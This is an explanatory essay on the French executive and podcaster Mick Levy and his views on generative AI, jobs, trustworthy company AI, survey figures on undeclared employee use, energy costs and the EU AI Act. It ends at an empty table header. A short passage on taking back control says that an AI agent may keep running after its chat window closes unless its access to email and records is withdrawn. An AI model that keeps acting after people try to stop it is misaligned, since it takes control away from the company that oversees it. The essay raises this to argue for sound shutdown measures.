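# Mick Levy on generative AI, ChatGPT and their risks to society

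## Who Mick Levy is and where these views appear

Mick Levy (also spelled Lévy) is strategy and innovation director at Orange Business, the part of the French telecoms group Orange that serves companies. Levy wrote a 2021 book on how firms can use their data and co-founded Trench Tech, a French podcast on what technology does to society. Since the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Levy has commented on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code from patterns learned in large amounts of data) both as an executive of a firm that sells it and as a host of a podcast where it is questioned. Readers of any of this commentary can fairly ask whether the two roles are compatible, a question that also applied before ChatGPT.

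### More than twenty years in company data

Levy helps companies use information they already hold. The software company Splunk interviewed Levy for its video series on data some time after April 2022. Levy was then innovation director at Business & Decision, a data consultancy in the Orange group, and mentioned 22 years in the field, which puts the start of Levy's career at around 2000. It is less clear when Levy took the current title, because Orange Business's author page gives it without a year. The comment form under one of Levy's pieces on that site still names Business & Decision as the company that handles readers' email addresses.

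The articles on that author page follow changing fashions in business computing. The first are about big data, followed by a one-minute video about the GDPR, the European data protection law, which the page calls a hot topic for 2017. Next is a series on data mesh, which divides responsibility for data among a company's departments. The newest pieces cover the best uses of generative AI in business, how to deploy it in four steps, how to feed it a company's own documents, and how to make it trustworthy.

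The 2021 book came out between the fashions for big data and for ChatGPT. Its title, *Sortez vos données du frigo*, means "Get your data out of the fridge", the fridge being the company database, where most information sits unused. In *How to exploit company Data regardless of activity sector?*, an interview with the journalist Isabelle Barth dated 2 September, Levy (2021) argued that companies were wasting their data. They had spent years optimising production, logistics and staff, but had overlooked an asset that only they possessed. Levy said that firms exploit only 32% of their data, but did not say who had measured this or how, so the figure is better taken as a slogan than as a measurement.

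Levy gave the example of a small firm that sold medals and gifts to town halls for weddings and civil naming ceremonies. It used public data to forecast births and marriages in each French town, and planned its production accordingly. A factory can also train software on pictures of its production line to detect defects automatically. In large companies, departments often keep separate systems, and one customer may have a record in four or five of them. Levy calls this the tragedy of silos, and claimed to have seen a customer with twenty records. Levy advised companies to recognise data as an asset, try a few concrete uses quickly, and then build an organisation around it.

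Levy was concerned with trust in algorithms before ChatGPT appeared. Dunod's blurb for *Sortez vos données du frigo* includes the question of how to establish algorithms worthy of trust. A blurb is sales copy, but the contents list supports it, since the title of chapter 10 is a question about whether data, AI and ethics make an impossible equation. Barth was discussing the book with Levy in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

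### "Intensive and responsible"

Dunod presents the book as a manifesto for an "intensive and responsible" use of data, and Splunk quotes almost the same phrase, with AI added, to describe the cause Levy campaigns for. The two aims can conflict, because intensive use means gathering more data, combining it across departments and finding new purposes for old records, while responsible use sometimes means not using a record at all. The GDPR makes part of this restraint a legal duty, since a company may collect personal data only for stated purposes, and only as much as those purposes require.

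Levy's example of forecasting weddings from town statistics exposes nobody. But merging twenty records of the same customer reveals more than any one department knew, and the customer may have provided each piece of information for a separate reason. In the 2021 interview, Levy called it imperative to show customers that the company knows them, but did not mention privacy. Barth did not ask about it either, and the conversation was short and made for a business channel, so it would be unfair to read much into the omission. Still, the programme included three practical steps for its intensive half and none for its responsible half.

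Data governance, the rules on data ownership, quality and access, is probably the best candidate for connecting them. The title of Chapter 9 of the book defines governance as both the control of data and the ability to exploit it. That seems right, since a firm that does not know what data it holds can neither profit from it nor protect it. But this kind of governance helps a firm manage a use of data it has already chosen, and is much less help in deciding which profitable uses to refuse.

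### Trench Tech

Levy discusses the second adjective at length on the podcast. Its slogan is "Esprits critiques pour tech éthique", roughly "critical minds for ethical tech". Laura Sibony, herself one of the programme's columnists, names Levy as a co-founder in *L'iA en minuscules*. No exact founding date is on record. The *Trench Tech* page on Rephonic, a podcast tracker, gives only "3 years ago", without a date to count from, and lists 273 episodes at a rate of two a week. The *Trench Tech* entry from Waag, an Amsterdam institute for technology and society, describes a weekly talk show. Both frequencies can be right because the producers also release extracts and single columns as separate episodes.

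A full episode runs for about an hour. Trench Tech's *Guerre de l'information*, recorded on 23 February 2024 with David Colon, who wrote a book on information warfare, follows the usual format of a three-part interview, with two short columns by regular contributors between the parts and a debrief at the end. Trench Tech's *All Star iA quels nouveaux équilibres*, recorded before an audience on 7 November 2024, used a different format, in which three guests each gave a pitch and then debated whether AI enhances or diminishes people, and whether it makes society more or less democratic.

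Cyrille Chaudoit, Thibaut Le Masne and Levy hosted the programme that evening. The credits for two later Trench Tech episodes, *Notre numérique n'est-il qu'une parenthèse ?*, recorded on 21 March 2025, and *Technofascisme*, of 4 September 2025, listed only Chaudoit and Levy.

### What ChatGPT does

ChatGPT is a chatbot that writes replies to a user's typed questions and instructions. According to LexisNexis, a legal information company, it reached 100 million monthly users and grew faster than any earlier consumer application. For people in Levy's line of work, it was also a different kind of AI. The AI in the 2021 interview checked pictures of products for defects, while generative AI creates new material such as letters, pictures or code.

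ChatGPT runs on a large language model. AEGE's *Retour d'expérience*, a write-up of a round table, explains that the makers of such a model train it on a large body of text to predict the next word. Given the words "She put the milk back in the", the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary: perhaps 80% for "fridge", 5% for "bag", and next to nothing for "parliament". It picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the sentence and repeats the calculation for the next word. (Strictly, it works with fragments of words.) In training, the model makes such predictions on real text, and after each one the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next word a higher probability. Over billions of repetitions, this rewards grammar, then style, then a great deal of factual knowledge, since all of them help with prediction. OpenAI then trained the model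 further on people's judgements of its answers, so that it would respond to a question instead of continuing the text.

The mathematician Cédric Villani, who won the Fields Medal in 2010, concludes from this that ChatGPT does not think and is a sophisticated formula that applies statistics to a body of texts. Villani also wrote the introduction to Levy's later book, *iA MANiA*, but the argument is Villani's own. It is a fair description of how ChatGPT works, but it does not settle how much ChatGPT can do, because predicting the next line of a working program or a sound proof is a way of producing one, and developers have since given their models further training and tools such as web search.

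Next-word prediction also explains hallucinations, the false answers that a model presents as if they were true. Suppose someone asks a model where Mick Levy went to school. If the training text held little on the subject, the model can still calculate which school names would fit the sentence, and it may well give one. Next-word prediction does not by itself check the answer against the facts. An invented school is stated as confidently as a correct one, so fluency is not evidence of accuracy. Giving the model reliable documents to consult makes such errors rarer but does not eliminate them.

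### What Orange Business sells

Orange Business sells Live Intelligence, a ready-made generative AI service for companies that it launched in 2024. Ducrot, its director of data and AI products, presents the service in *Generative AI*. The company markets it largely on safety and control. At an industry conference in April 2026, Orange Business' AI chief, Miguel Alvarez, made what Blackman, in *We have some muscle*, calls a sovereignty pitch, saying that the platform offers several leading models on infrastructure that keeps customers' data under European control. Raby (2026), in *Orange lance un mode hébergé en France pour son IA d'entreprise*, reports that in November the company added a protected mode that Orange itself runs in France.

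Orange Business thus uses responsibility as a selling point. In an advice note for clients, Orange Business (2026) quotes an Orange employee who says that offering staff Live Intelligence gives the firm the image of a responsible company. In the same note, it cites McKinsey's finding that only 1% of executives call their generative AI deployment mature, and then offers help. When someone from Orange Business warns that public chatbots leak data, or that firms struggle to get past the pilot stage, the warning may be correct, but it also describes a problem that the company charges to solve.

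Because of this interest, claims by Levy that would send customers towards Live Intelligence need support from another source. Levy also makes some claims that would put customers off, and these deserve more credit than usual. In the Splunk interview, Levy promoted a one-day data mesh workshop run by Business & Decision, but also agreed with the specialists who call a full data mesh a utopia and added that no company could boast of having one. The interview was not entirely impartial, however, since Levy also praised Splunk on Splunk's own site.

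### Whose words are whose

Articles Levy signed and direct quotations give Levy's own views, though a quotation may contain little detail. Splunk's *The Resilience of the Future*, an e-book drawn from interviews, quotes Levy as saying that "Agentic AI will play a key role through proactive action". Agentic AI refers to AI agents, which receive a goal and carry out a series of actions to reach it. The quotation shows that Levy expects these systems to matter, but not why or by when.

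Texts in the company's voice are not evidence of Levy's own views. Orange Business' *Manifesto IA générative* (2025) uses "we" throughout its account of a survey of 400 companies, 96% of which said they had to revise their cybersecurity strategy because of generative AI. Levy may agree with all of it, but the manifesto is evidence only of what the company wanted to tell its clients. Signed pieces by colleagues such as Ducrot are not evidence of Levy's views either.

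The podcast needs the most care, because every episode credits Levy, whoever is talking. An episode's subject shows what the hosts thought was worth an episode, but not what they concluded, and they choose guests who disagree. The 2024 debate brought together Marius Bertolucci, who had written a book about humans diminished by AI, and Fatie Toko, who had written one on whether tech could save the world. When the hosts discussed AI and work with Apolline Guillot in Trench Tech's *IA et travail* on 28 November 2025, the claims she made were her own.

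Billat, not Levy, is the author of the programme's early piece on ChatGPT, an instalment of the column "Patch Tech" that covers ChatGPT's possible effects on jobs and its costs. The column comes from an episode with Chloé Hermary as guest, and its page has no date. Rephonic's listing includes a first-person quotation about AI projects that are really projects of "management algorithmique", or management by algorithm. The listing does not name the speaker, and there is no good reason to credit the quotation to a host.

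The record of Levy's views is fairly narrow. It consists of signed articles on an employer's site, interviews with trade outlets and vendors, and what he says on air under his own name. Searches under both spellings of his name turn up this kind of material rather than interviews in the general press. They also turn up a different person, Michel Lévy-Provençal, who hosts the podcast TED en Français.

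## What generative AI can do and how it changes work

Levy treats generative AI as the latest stage of a longer history. "The AI revolution began 20 years ago," Levy said in Orange Business' *Established AI practices and new promises ahead* (2024), pointing to pioneering companies that had put algorithms at the core of their processes long before ChatGPT. That is true only if AI includes several quite different technologies, which Levy sorts into three families in the Orange Business papers and four in a later book.

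### Four families of AI

Analytical AI works on structured data, which fits in a table. It relies on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases. One industrial client of Orange Business used live sensor readings to predict failures in a critical piece of equipment. A model can do this once it has learned which readings tend to come before a breakdown. According to Orange Business, the project saved several million euros and paid for itself within a year.

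Perceptive AI recognises things in images, speech and text. It relies on deep learning, a kind of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Orange Business' 2023 white paper on generative AI, whose eleven contributors include Levy, traces its rise to 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky ran such a network on graphics cards. For example, a pharmaceutical group now has cameras that automatically check quality along its production lines.

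Generative AI, the third family, is usually based on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer works out how strongly each word in a passage relates to the others. In an article on business applications, Levy (2025) divides the uses of generative AI into writing content, digesting documents and holding conversations. One bank uses it to translate old Cobol programs into a modern programming language, which its IT department had wanted to do for years.

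In agentic AI, a coordinating model splits the user's goal into tasks and assigns them to other AI systems. For example, Orange Business has built agents for its field technicians.

Levy added the agentic family in his 285-page book *iA MANiA*, and in its subtitle he promises companies lasting value from AI. Sibony reviewed the book warmly, but she is a columnist on Levy's podcast, so her praise is weak evidence of its quality. Her summary of the contents is still useful, though she doesn't give a publisher or publication date. The book contains 101 uses of AI, the same number Dunod advertised for the 2021 book.

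Sibony also explains the odd capitals in the title. The French abbreviation for artificial intelligence is IA, but Levy writes "iA", with a lowercase "i" for "intelligence", to demystify the technology and avoid crediting it with human qualities. In her account, it does not deserve the capital letter that people give to Justice, Truth and Love. Dunod's blurb for the 2021 book already uses "iA", so the spelling probably predates ChatGPT.

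### A twenty-year revolution

A chart in the 2023 white paper, repeated in simpler form in the 2025 one, dates the first three families to 2000, 2010 and 2020. On that timeline, a firm that used machine learning to forecast its sales in 2005 was already part of the revolution. The timeline is useful for executives who think AI means chatbots, since the industrial client's millions came from the oldest family. It also serves the commercial interests of a consultancy that had been selling such projects for years.

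"Revolution" is a strong word for something that specialists did in a few firms and most employees never noticed. According to the 2023 white paper, the real break came when anyone could give a computer instructions in ordinary language. By that measure, the revolution began in November 2022. Levy's date is reasonable for the technology in pioneering companies, but much too early for what most people experienced at work.

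The boundaries between the families have also weakened. Orange Business describes an online marketplace with hundreds of thousands of products, which sellers often put in the wrong category. According to Aurélie Gonçalves, a manager at the company, this can reduce a product's sales by 20 to 30%. Sorting products is a task for the perceptive family, and a deep learning model of that kind correctly sorted 85% of the catalogue. A generative model helped with the remaining 15%, and the marketplace then used its results to retrain the first model.

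Customer service has changed in a similar way. Levy recalls earlier algorithms that sorted incoming emails and sent each to the right person. A single large language model can now do the sorting, summarise the customer's history, judge the customer's mood and draft a reply. The fourth family, agents, differs from the third mainly in what people allow the model to do, because an agent is usually a language model with tools and permission to use them.

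The classification is a poor guide to how much one general model can do, but it still helps a company choose a tool. For example, a retailer that wants to predict next month's sales from a table of past sales rarely needs a chatbot, and a small model that does one job is usually cheaper to run.

### Fast adoption, slow value

"No technology has ever been adopted this fast," Levy says in Orange Business' 2025 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence*. ChatGPT had a million users after five days and more than 300 million by early 2025. OpenAI's "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Nobody disputes the speed, but the record is hard to prove because "adopted" can mean one visit or daily use.

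Most of the paper deals with the period after the excitement, when companies had run many tests and small pilots that often produced little lasting value. According to an unsigned editorial, a "bubble of illusions" has burst and AI does not create value spontaneously. Aliette Mousnier-Lompré, the chief executive of Orange Business, asked whether companies could turn the technology "into euros" and said some valuations had lost touch with economic fundamentals.

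Alongside her remarks, but not in her quoted words, the paper cites Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones. Michael Deheneffe, another Orange Business director, had already made the same point in the 2023 white paper. The law is hard to test because it does not specify when the short term ends, so a consultant can cite it whether a client's project has failed or succeeded. The paper's example is the internet, which took ten years to produce viable business models. The same delay would put generative AI's payoff in about 2032.

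According to the cover of *iA MANiA*, 88% of companies say they are doing AI, but only 6% get measurable value from it. Sibony repeats the figures without saying who collected them, but they are consistent with the white paper's account and unflattering to the industry Levy works in.

### Assistants and transformed processes

Levy's remedy is to give every employee an assistant for everyday tasks while, at the same time, "identifying high-potential use cases that enable transformation and value at scale". Luc Barnaud, head of data and AI at the French banking group BPCE, describes almost the same two approaches in the white paper and warns that "AI for everyone" is 70 to 80% a matter of people and change.

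An everyday assistant might turn a meeting into minutes and a list of actions. Levy expects office software makers to build such functions into their products, so a firm's competitors will have them too. According to Sibony, Levy compares them in *iA MANiA* with calculators, spreadsheets and email, which all saved time but no longer give any company an advantage. She adds, apparently paraphrasing Levy, that the time saved often goes into checking the AI's work or comes in pieces too small to use.

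Figures from Levy's employer, Orange, make this doubt more concrete. *Live Intelligence*, a page about the group's internal assistant, reports that the tool saves each person three hours a week, according to a December 2025 survey. The page also lists 100,000 users since launch and 25.9 million queries over twelve months, or about five queries per user per week. At that rate, each query would have to save an average of 36 minutes, which is hard to believe.

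Many of those 100,000 people have probably stopped using the assistant or joined recently. If only 20,000 were active, they would each make about 25 queries a week and would need to save some seven minutes per query. That is plausible, but the average saving across all 100,000 would then be about 36 minutes a week. The survey may well be accurate for the people who answered it, but I would not use it to estimate the whole workforce's gain.

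Levy's customer-service example illustrates the second route. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company receives 10,000 emails a day and an employee needs six minutes for each. A system connected to the company's records sorts every message, summarises the customer's past dealings and proposes a reply, which the employee checks and sends in four minutes. The company saves about 330 hours a day, the work of more than 40 people. The time is saved in one department and on one task, so a manager can measure it and reorganise the work around it. A rival cannot simply buy the same result, because it depends on the company's own records.

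The two routes are also connected. Levy (2024) advises companies to start by giving staff a general model in a secure environment, partly to stop them using public tools in secret. People who use it every day then notice where something more ambitious would help, and the company adds its own data one use at a time. Orange Business (2026) followed roughly this course. It counts more than 20,000 personal AI agents, and central teams turned about 300 of them into "official" ones. That is about 1.5%, which seems a sensible ratio for cheap experiments, though the company does not say what the 300 have earned.

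### The forecast about agents

In the 2025 white paper, Levy predicted that multimodality and agents would dominate decision-makers' agendas in the coming years. Multimodality lets people communicate with a model through voice, images and video as well as text. According to the paper, this next wave would take place over three to five years.

French public bodies quickly took up the subject of AI agents. In February, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, the French advisory council on AI and digital technology, published *Artificial Intelligence in the Agentic Age* (2026), a note that remarked on the many headlines about AI colleagues and AI that books holidays. The French data protection authority followed in August with *Agentic AI*, in which Darous (2026) found no generally accepted definition of the term and noted that an OECD report had collected about ten.

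This makes counts of agents hard to interpret. One of Orange Business's 20,000 personal agents could be a system that carries out a long series of actions, or a chatbot with saved instructions. Agents also seem to have been still a small part of daily work at Orange, which reports 455,000 uses of agents, compared with 25.9 million queries to the assistant in a year, though the two counts may cover different periods.

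The evidence from software is much stronger. Orange Business' *The different types of generative AI use cases in business* (2024) told clients that a tool could produce "several hundred lines" of good code from a description. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Anthropic's model Claude converted Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days under the supervision of one engineer.

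In a project of similar size, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, according to "The Codebase Rewrite is Back" (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). The rebuilt software has more than 800,000 lines of code, and the AI bill was about $120,000. One engineer led most of the work with a team in support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

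Agents are unusually well suited to rewriting software, because the old program shows what the new one should do and engineers can compare the two. Few office tasks can be checked this way. Even so, these projects go far beyond what most business commentary expected. Levy judged better in backing agents than his colleague Didier Gaultier, who had argued in the 2023 white paper that generative AI on its existing designs would "soon reach its limits" because the supply of text for training was running out.

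Levy's statement in the 2025 article that AI "cannot work alone" because the risk of errors is too great now looks less accurate. The Bun rewrite is not a strict counterexample, because an engineer supervised it. But Levy calls AI a "copilot", which suggests that a person does the work with its help. In these projects, the AI wrote most of the code, and a person directed and checked it.

Multimodality is harder to assess. Sibony reports that in *iA MANiA*, Levy imagines a person asking a video-capable AI where they lost their pen. Features like this can spread through ordinary products without being discussed in a boardroom, and the 2026 evidence on decision-makers' concerns is about agents.

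### Jobs and skills

Levy's signed articles describe AI as an adviser or sparring partner. They recommend training, starting with senior managers, followed by workshops in which employees look for uses in their own work. Levy also warns that AI projects change how people work, so companies must manage that change. The articles do not estimate how many jobs AI will create or destroy, and Sibony says that *iA MANiA* leaves aside speculation about replacing people.

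In the article on business uses, Levy twice cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that conversational AI would cut labour costs in contact centres by $80 billion by 2026. Labour costs are mostly pay, so savings of that size would mean paying for many fewer hours. The company in the email example above must also decide what to do with the time of 40 people. It could answer customers better, move staff to other work or employ fewer of them, and it could call the software a copilot in any of these cases.

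The productivity studies that Orange Business cites do not settle the question either. Its 2023 white paper mentions gains of 14% from a Stanford study and 40% from MIT researchers as if they applied to business in general, but the Stanford study covered customer-support staff and the MIT study was an experiment with short writing tasks. The Stanford result does support Levy's view that contact centres would be among the first to benefit.

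In November 2025, Levy and Chaudoit hosted Apolline Guillot, editor-in-chief of the philosophy magazine Philonomist, on the Trench Tech podcast. The episode covered a side of work that the company papers mostly leave out. Its headings include the questions of whether AI continues an industrial tradition of putting productivity before people, and whether it is people or their work that should adapt. Guillot's themes, in the programme's wording, were darker than anything in Levy's articles: a promise of emancipation that produces a new alienation, the loss of cooperation when companies optimise everything, and "Promethean shame", the inferiority people feel when they compare themselves with machines.

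US employment figures for 2026 show no collapse. "November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs" (HRD America, December 2026) reported unemployment of 4.0% and stalled hiring. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies had attributed to AI ("Goldman crunches the layoff math", Fortune, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, a small number for the American labour market. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend.

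The layoff count depends on what employers say, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. It also leaves out people companies never hired. Goldman sees AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech. These areas overlap closely with the uses Levy recommends, such as product descriptions, advertising images and contact centres.

Young people may already be reacting to AI's effect on jobs. Business Standard reported in "Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs" (October 2026) that undergraduate enrolment in computing had dropped by more than 12% in a year. In an interview about tech CVs, Orange described writing instructions for AI as now "as basic as writing an email or using Excel", so learning it will not make an applicant stand out. Levy's advice on training is sound for people who already have a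 job, but it offers little to those looking for their first one.

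## What makes a company's AI trustworthy

Job seekers are also the hardest case for Levy's account of trustworthy AI. In *How can we deploy trustworthy AI?*, Levy (2024) sets disinformation aside as too large a subject, dismisses some fears as irrational, and concentrates on what a single company can control. The article, which Orange Business updated in August 2025, ends with twelve things for companies to do.

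Levy starts from the Académie française's definition of ethics, which covers reflection on human conduct and the moral principles of a profession. Because culture, profession and field of activity shape those principles, Levy concludes that ethics cannot be a fixed set of rules. For a company, the practical question is where it is acceptable to use AI, for which people, and under what conditions.

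It makes sense to start with how a tool is used, because the same tool can be harmless in one setting and not in another. A list of approved tools would not show this difference. Few people would mind a model that summarises the weekly sales meeting, but an employee might well object to the same model at a disciplinary hearing, where a mistake in the summary could lead to their dismissal.

Levy also argues that companies have reason to care, because only 31% of French people trust AI, compared with 75% of Indians. He also cites the AIAAIC database, whose count of AI incidents and controversies rose from 10 in 2012 to 260 in 2021. The figures predate ChatGPT, and part of the rise probably reflects more people using AI and more journalists writing about it.

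### Acceptable to whom?

Suppose that 400 people apply for a job and a program passes the best 40 to the hiring manager. The manager saves days of reading, finds several good candidates and is happy with the program. The other 360 receive a polite refusal without knowing that a program rejected them, and the manager never sees their CVs. If the program marks down everyone with a career gap, neither the applicants nor the manager will notice.

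Levy's test covers the 360 because it includes people exposed to an application as well as its users. But the 360 cannot accept or refuse something they have never heard of, and the manager's satisfaction is evidence only about the 40. Acceptance is also a poor guide to what is acceptable. Applicants who badly need work may agree to almost anything, while other people may reject a harmless system because they read something alarming about AI.

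Levy lets each company choose its own uses, limits and safeguards for AI, which leaves the decision to the party that saves money by using it. Staff representatives can speak for employees, but nobody in the firm represents rejected applicants. A better test would be whether applicants would still think the process fair if they knew how the program ranked them and could challenge a rejection.

The company could also ask a recruiter to read 36 of the 360 rejected CVs, chosen at random. If the recruiter would have interviewed six of those people, the program probably rejected about 60 good candidates.

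EU law limits the company's choice. The European Commission's *AI Act* page notes that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is hard to tell whether a hiring decision was unfair. The law therefore classes CV-sorting software as high-risk.

### Fairness, transparency and accountability

Levy names three problems with machine learning, beginning with fairness. A model trained on biased data will learn the bias. For example, Levy says that Textio, an American software company, examined 167 job adverts that ChatGPT had drafted and found biases of age, gender and ethnicity.

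Textio's *ChatGPT writes job posts* reports that ChatGPT's drafts were mostly gender-neutral when the requests were simple, such as an advert for a frontend engineer. Some contained corporate jargon that, according to Textio, reduces applications from Black and Hispanic candidates, and adverts for technical jobs showed age bias. More detailed requests produced more bias, even when the details seemed harmless, such as a passion for learning and development.

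Textio sells software that spots bias in job adverts, so it stood to benefit from finding it. The number 167 appears only in a caption, while the text mentions hundreds of requests. The tests seem to date from early 2023, judging by the introduction to the series, Textio's *I wrote thousands of documents with ChatGPT*. The results are a good reason to check an advert before publishing it, but they are weak evidence about 2026 models.

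Levy's remedy is to run statistical tests on the training data and to recruit a wider range of developers. A company can test the data if it trains a small model on its own records. If it uses ChatGPT, it doesn't have OpenAI's training data, but it can still test the answers. Lippens (2023), in *Computer says ‘no’*, asked ChatGPT to rate fictitious applicants whose profiles differed only in their names, so any consistent difference in the ratings must be due to the names.

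The company in the example could run this test on its hiring program in an afternoon, but a rejected applicant couldn't run it without access to the program. Kyra Wilson, a University of Washington doctoral student who studies CV screening, said that many of these systems are proprietary and that, apart from a New York City law, no regulation required independent audits (University of Washington, 2024).

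Levy's first rule for transparency is that people must always know when they are dealing with an AI. Levy also wants companies to be able to explain how and why a system reached its conclusion, and suggests showing the sources it used, although citing a source is not the same as explaining an answer.

Suppose an employee asks a chatbot about parental leave, and it answers and links to the company's policy. The employee can check the answer against the policy, which is an excellent defence against hallucinations. But the link does not show why the model chose that document over a newer one, or even that the answer came from the document, since a model can write an answer from its training and attach a plausible link.

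This hardly matters for a question about leave, as long as the answer is right, but it matters a great deal in hiring. The program's output might correctly cite a CV's lack of management experience as the reason for a low score, when the score actually depended on the applicant's name. Reading the citation would not expose this, but changing the name and running the program again would.

Levy's third problem is accountability. A company remains fully responsible, including legally, for the AI it deploys, and automation can multiply a mistake. A prejudiced recruiter might turn away dozens of people, but a program can apply the same prejudice to every applicant in every branch of the company. Levy recommends considering ethics early in a project, when changes are easier to make.

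That is good advice, but it does not settle who must act when something goes wrong. "The company" may be thousands of people, and it may have bought the program from another company. The AI Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The company itself needs a named manager who is accountable for the system and has the power to change or withdraw it.

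### The twelve actions

Levy assigns six actions to data scientists and other AI specialists, and six to the company as a whole. Customers and rejected applicants could check only some of them.

| Who acts | Action | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Build ethics into each project from the start | Almost nothing, as the work is internal |
| Specialists | Check that training data are representative and inclusive | Little, unless the developer releases the data |
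| Specialists | Test algorithms against clear ethical criteria | The answers, with access to the system |
| Specialists | Audit running systems regularly | The results, if the company publishes them |
| Specialists | Apply frugal AI principles | Energy figures, if the company publishes them |
| Specialists | Commit to a code such as the Data Scientist's Hippocratic Oath | The signature, but not the conduct |
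| Company | Comply with the GDPR and the AI Act | Regulators can investigate; the public sees little |
| Company | Appoint a chief ethics officer | The appointment, but not the officer's influence |
| Company | Establish a trust and ethics charter | The text, if it is public |
| Company | Raise awareness of AI's challenges and risks | Little, without asking the staff |
| Company | Be open with users about how it uses AI | Whether a chatbot identifies itself as one |
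| Company | Keep the ability to take back control from AI | Nothing, until the company has to do it |

The oath, the charter and the ethics officer are among the easiest measures to check, but they prove little, because a firm could have all three and never examine its hiring program. Test and audit results would be much more informative, yet Levy does not ask companies to publish them. If the company ran the name test every year and published the result, applicants would learn more from it than from a charter.

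Levy does not explain what taking back control involves. Somebody must have the authority to stop the system without asking the manager whose budget depends on it, and must also have a way to stop it. With an AI agent, that means withdrawing its access to email and company records, because closing the chat window may leave it running.

The company must then be able to work without the system, which may be the hardest part. The firm in the earlier example uses AI to answer customers' emails. If it has cut the 40 or so jobs that this saves, it will have too few people to answer all the emails without the AI. Its managers can still switch the system off, but they will be very reluctant to do so.

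Some of the saving therefore comes from giving up the fallback. A firm can keep part of that fallback by retaining enough trained staff for urgent messages, deciding in advance which messages can wait, and practising a day without the system. A business case for AI should include the cost of these measures.

### The 68% figure

Levy claims that 68% of employees use ChatGPT at work without their employer's knowledge, and infers that more than two in three companies are unintentionally sharing personal or confidential data with a public application. Using AI tools without an employer's knowledge or approval is called shadow AI, and a secure tool like those Orange Business sells is an obvious remedy.

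Orange Business uses the same number differently in its 2025 white paper, which cites the polling company Ifop as finding that 68% of employees *who use generative AI at work* do so without telling their manager. This is much closer to the original, Ifop's *Les Français et les IA génératives* (2023), an online survey of 1,008 adults for the consultancy Talan.

Only 16% of those adults used generative AI, and 7% of the sample, about 70 people, used it for work. Of these work users, 25% had told their manager, 52% had not, and 23% had no manager. Among those with a manager, then, 68% (52 ÷ 77) had not told them. That figure is based on roughly 54 people. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way.

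In a typical group of 1,000 employees, Levy's version would require 680 to be using generative AI for work without saying so. Ifop found that 21% of employees used generative AI at all, which would be 210 people in that group. Even if all of them used it for work and 68% kept quiet about it, that would be 143 people, or 14%. A more realistic estimate is lower, because only 44% of users in the survey used it for work. That gives about 92 people, of whom about 63 said nothing.

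Ifop's findings about employees don't support conclusions about companies either. Ifop interviewed individuals, not firms, and its question about managers did not cover what people had typed into the tools. Someone can ask ChatGPT for an Excel formula without revealing any company information. Not telling a manager about using a tool also doesn't prove that the employer is unaware of it, since the company may have provided the tool.

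Even so, undeclared use may well have reached most sizeable companies. If 6% of employees were secret users, spread evenly across companies, the chance of having at least one would be about 71% in a firm with 20 staff and close to 100% in a firm with several hundred. Levy had good reason to warn companies about shadow AI, but we cannot tell from the survey how many of them had leaked anything.

Newer figures were available when Orange Business updated the article. Ifop's *Les Français et les IA génératives* (2025), which surveyed 1,100 adults in March of that year, found that the share of users who had not told their manager had fallen to 49%. But over the same two years, people who used generative AI for work had grown from 7% to 17% of the sample, so undeclared users rose from about 3.6% of all adults to 6.3%.

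The 2025 survey also suggests training as a remedy, besides buying a secure tool. Of the people who used generative AI for work, 52% said their company encouraged it, but only 15% had both encouragement and training.

Levy's article uses the figure 68% a second time, for the share of French people who worry about the rise of generative AI, and credits it to the 2023 survey. Café IA (2025), a French public programme of discussions about AI, reports that this share was initially 69% and rose to 78% within a year. This result concerns the general public and is not evidence about shadow AI.

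### The cost of a shared model

Levy recommends adapting a ready-made model instead of training one from scratch, because this spreads the environmental impact of training over millions of uses. That lowers the average energy per use, but the climate is affected by the total, which grows with every use. Suppose that training a model uses 1,000 units of energy and each use adds 0.01. After 10,000 uses, the total is 1,100 units, or 0.11 per use. After 1,000,000 uses, the average has dropped to 0.011, but the total has risen to 11,000.

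Levy is right if the alternative is for every company to train its own model. If 100 companies each did so and made 10,000 uses, they would consume 110,000 units between them, ten times as much as with one shared model. But very few companies would have trained a large language model. Without a shared one, most would have used none, so sharing increases their consumption.

In the shared case, use accounts for 10,000 of the 11,000 units. Heavy use is realistic, since Orange's assistant answers millions of queries a year. Levy's other recommendation, frugal AI, addresses this more directly by designing AI to need less data, computing power and energy. Levy traces the idea to a 2019 appeal by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI. If a smaller model cut each use to 0.002 units, a million uses and the original training would take 3,000 units in all.

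According to the Orange Business white paper, the pharmaceutical group Pierre Fabre gave its internal assistant an eco-mode that sends questions to models that consume less. The paper also describes an algorithm that helps Orange find mobile antennas with abnormal power consumption, and reports a 5% energy saving from its first version. This algorithm saves energy outside the AI itself, and the paper does not state how much energy the algorithm uses.

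At the end of the paper, Levy says environmental impact must be "at the heart of organizations' AI strategies". The twelve actions include frugality but not measurement, so a company could follow them, choose an efficient model and still consume more every year.

### The AI Act in December 2026

Levy tells companies to sort their uses of AI into four levels of risk (minimal, limited, high and unacceptable) and to take precautions that match each level. This is still a sound summary of how the AI Act treats AI systems, and an inventory of those systems remains the right first step. But the article's legal news is badly out of date. Even after its August 2025 update, the article describes a draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, although the final law had by then been in force for a year.

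The article also omits the separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, explains that these rules depend on what a model can do.

The EU amended the law in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates.

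| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
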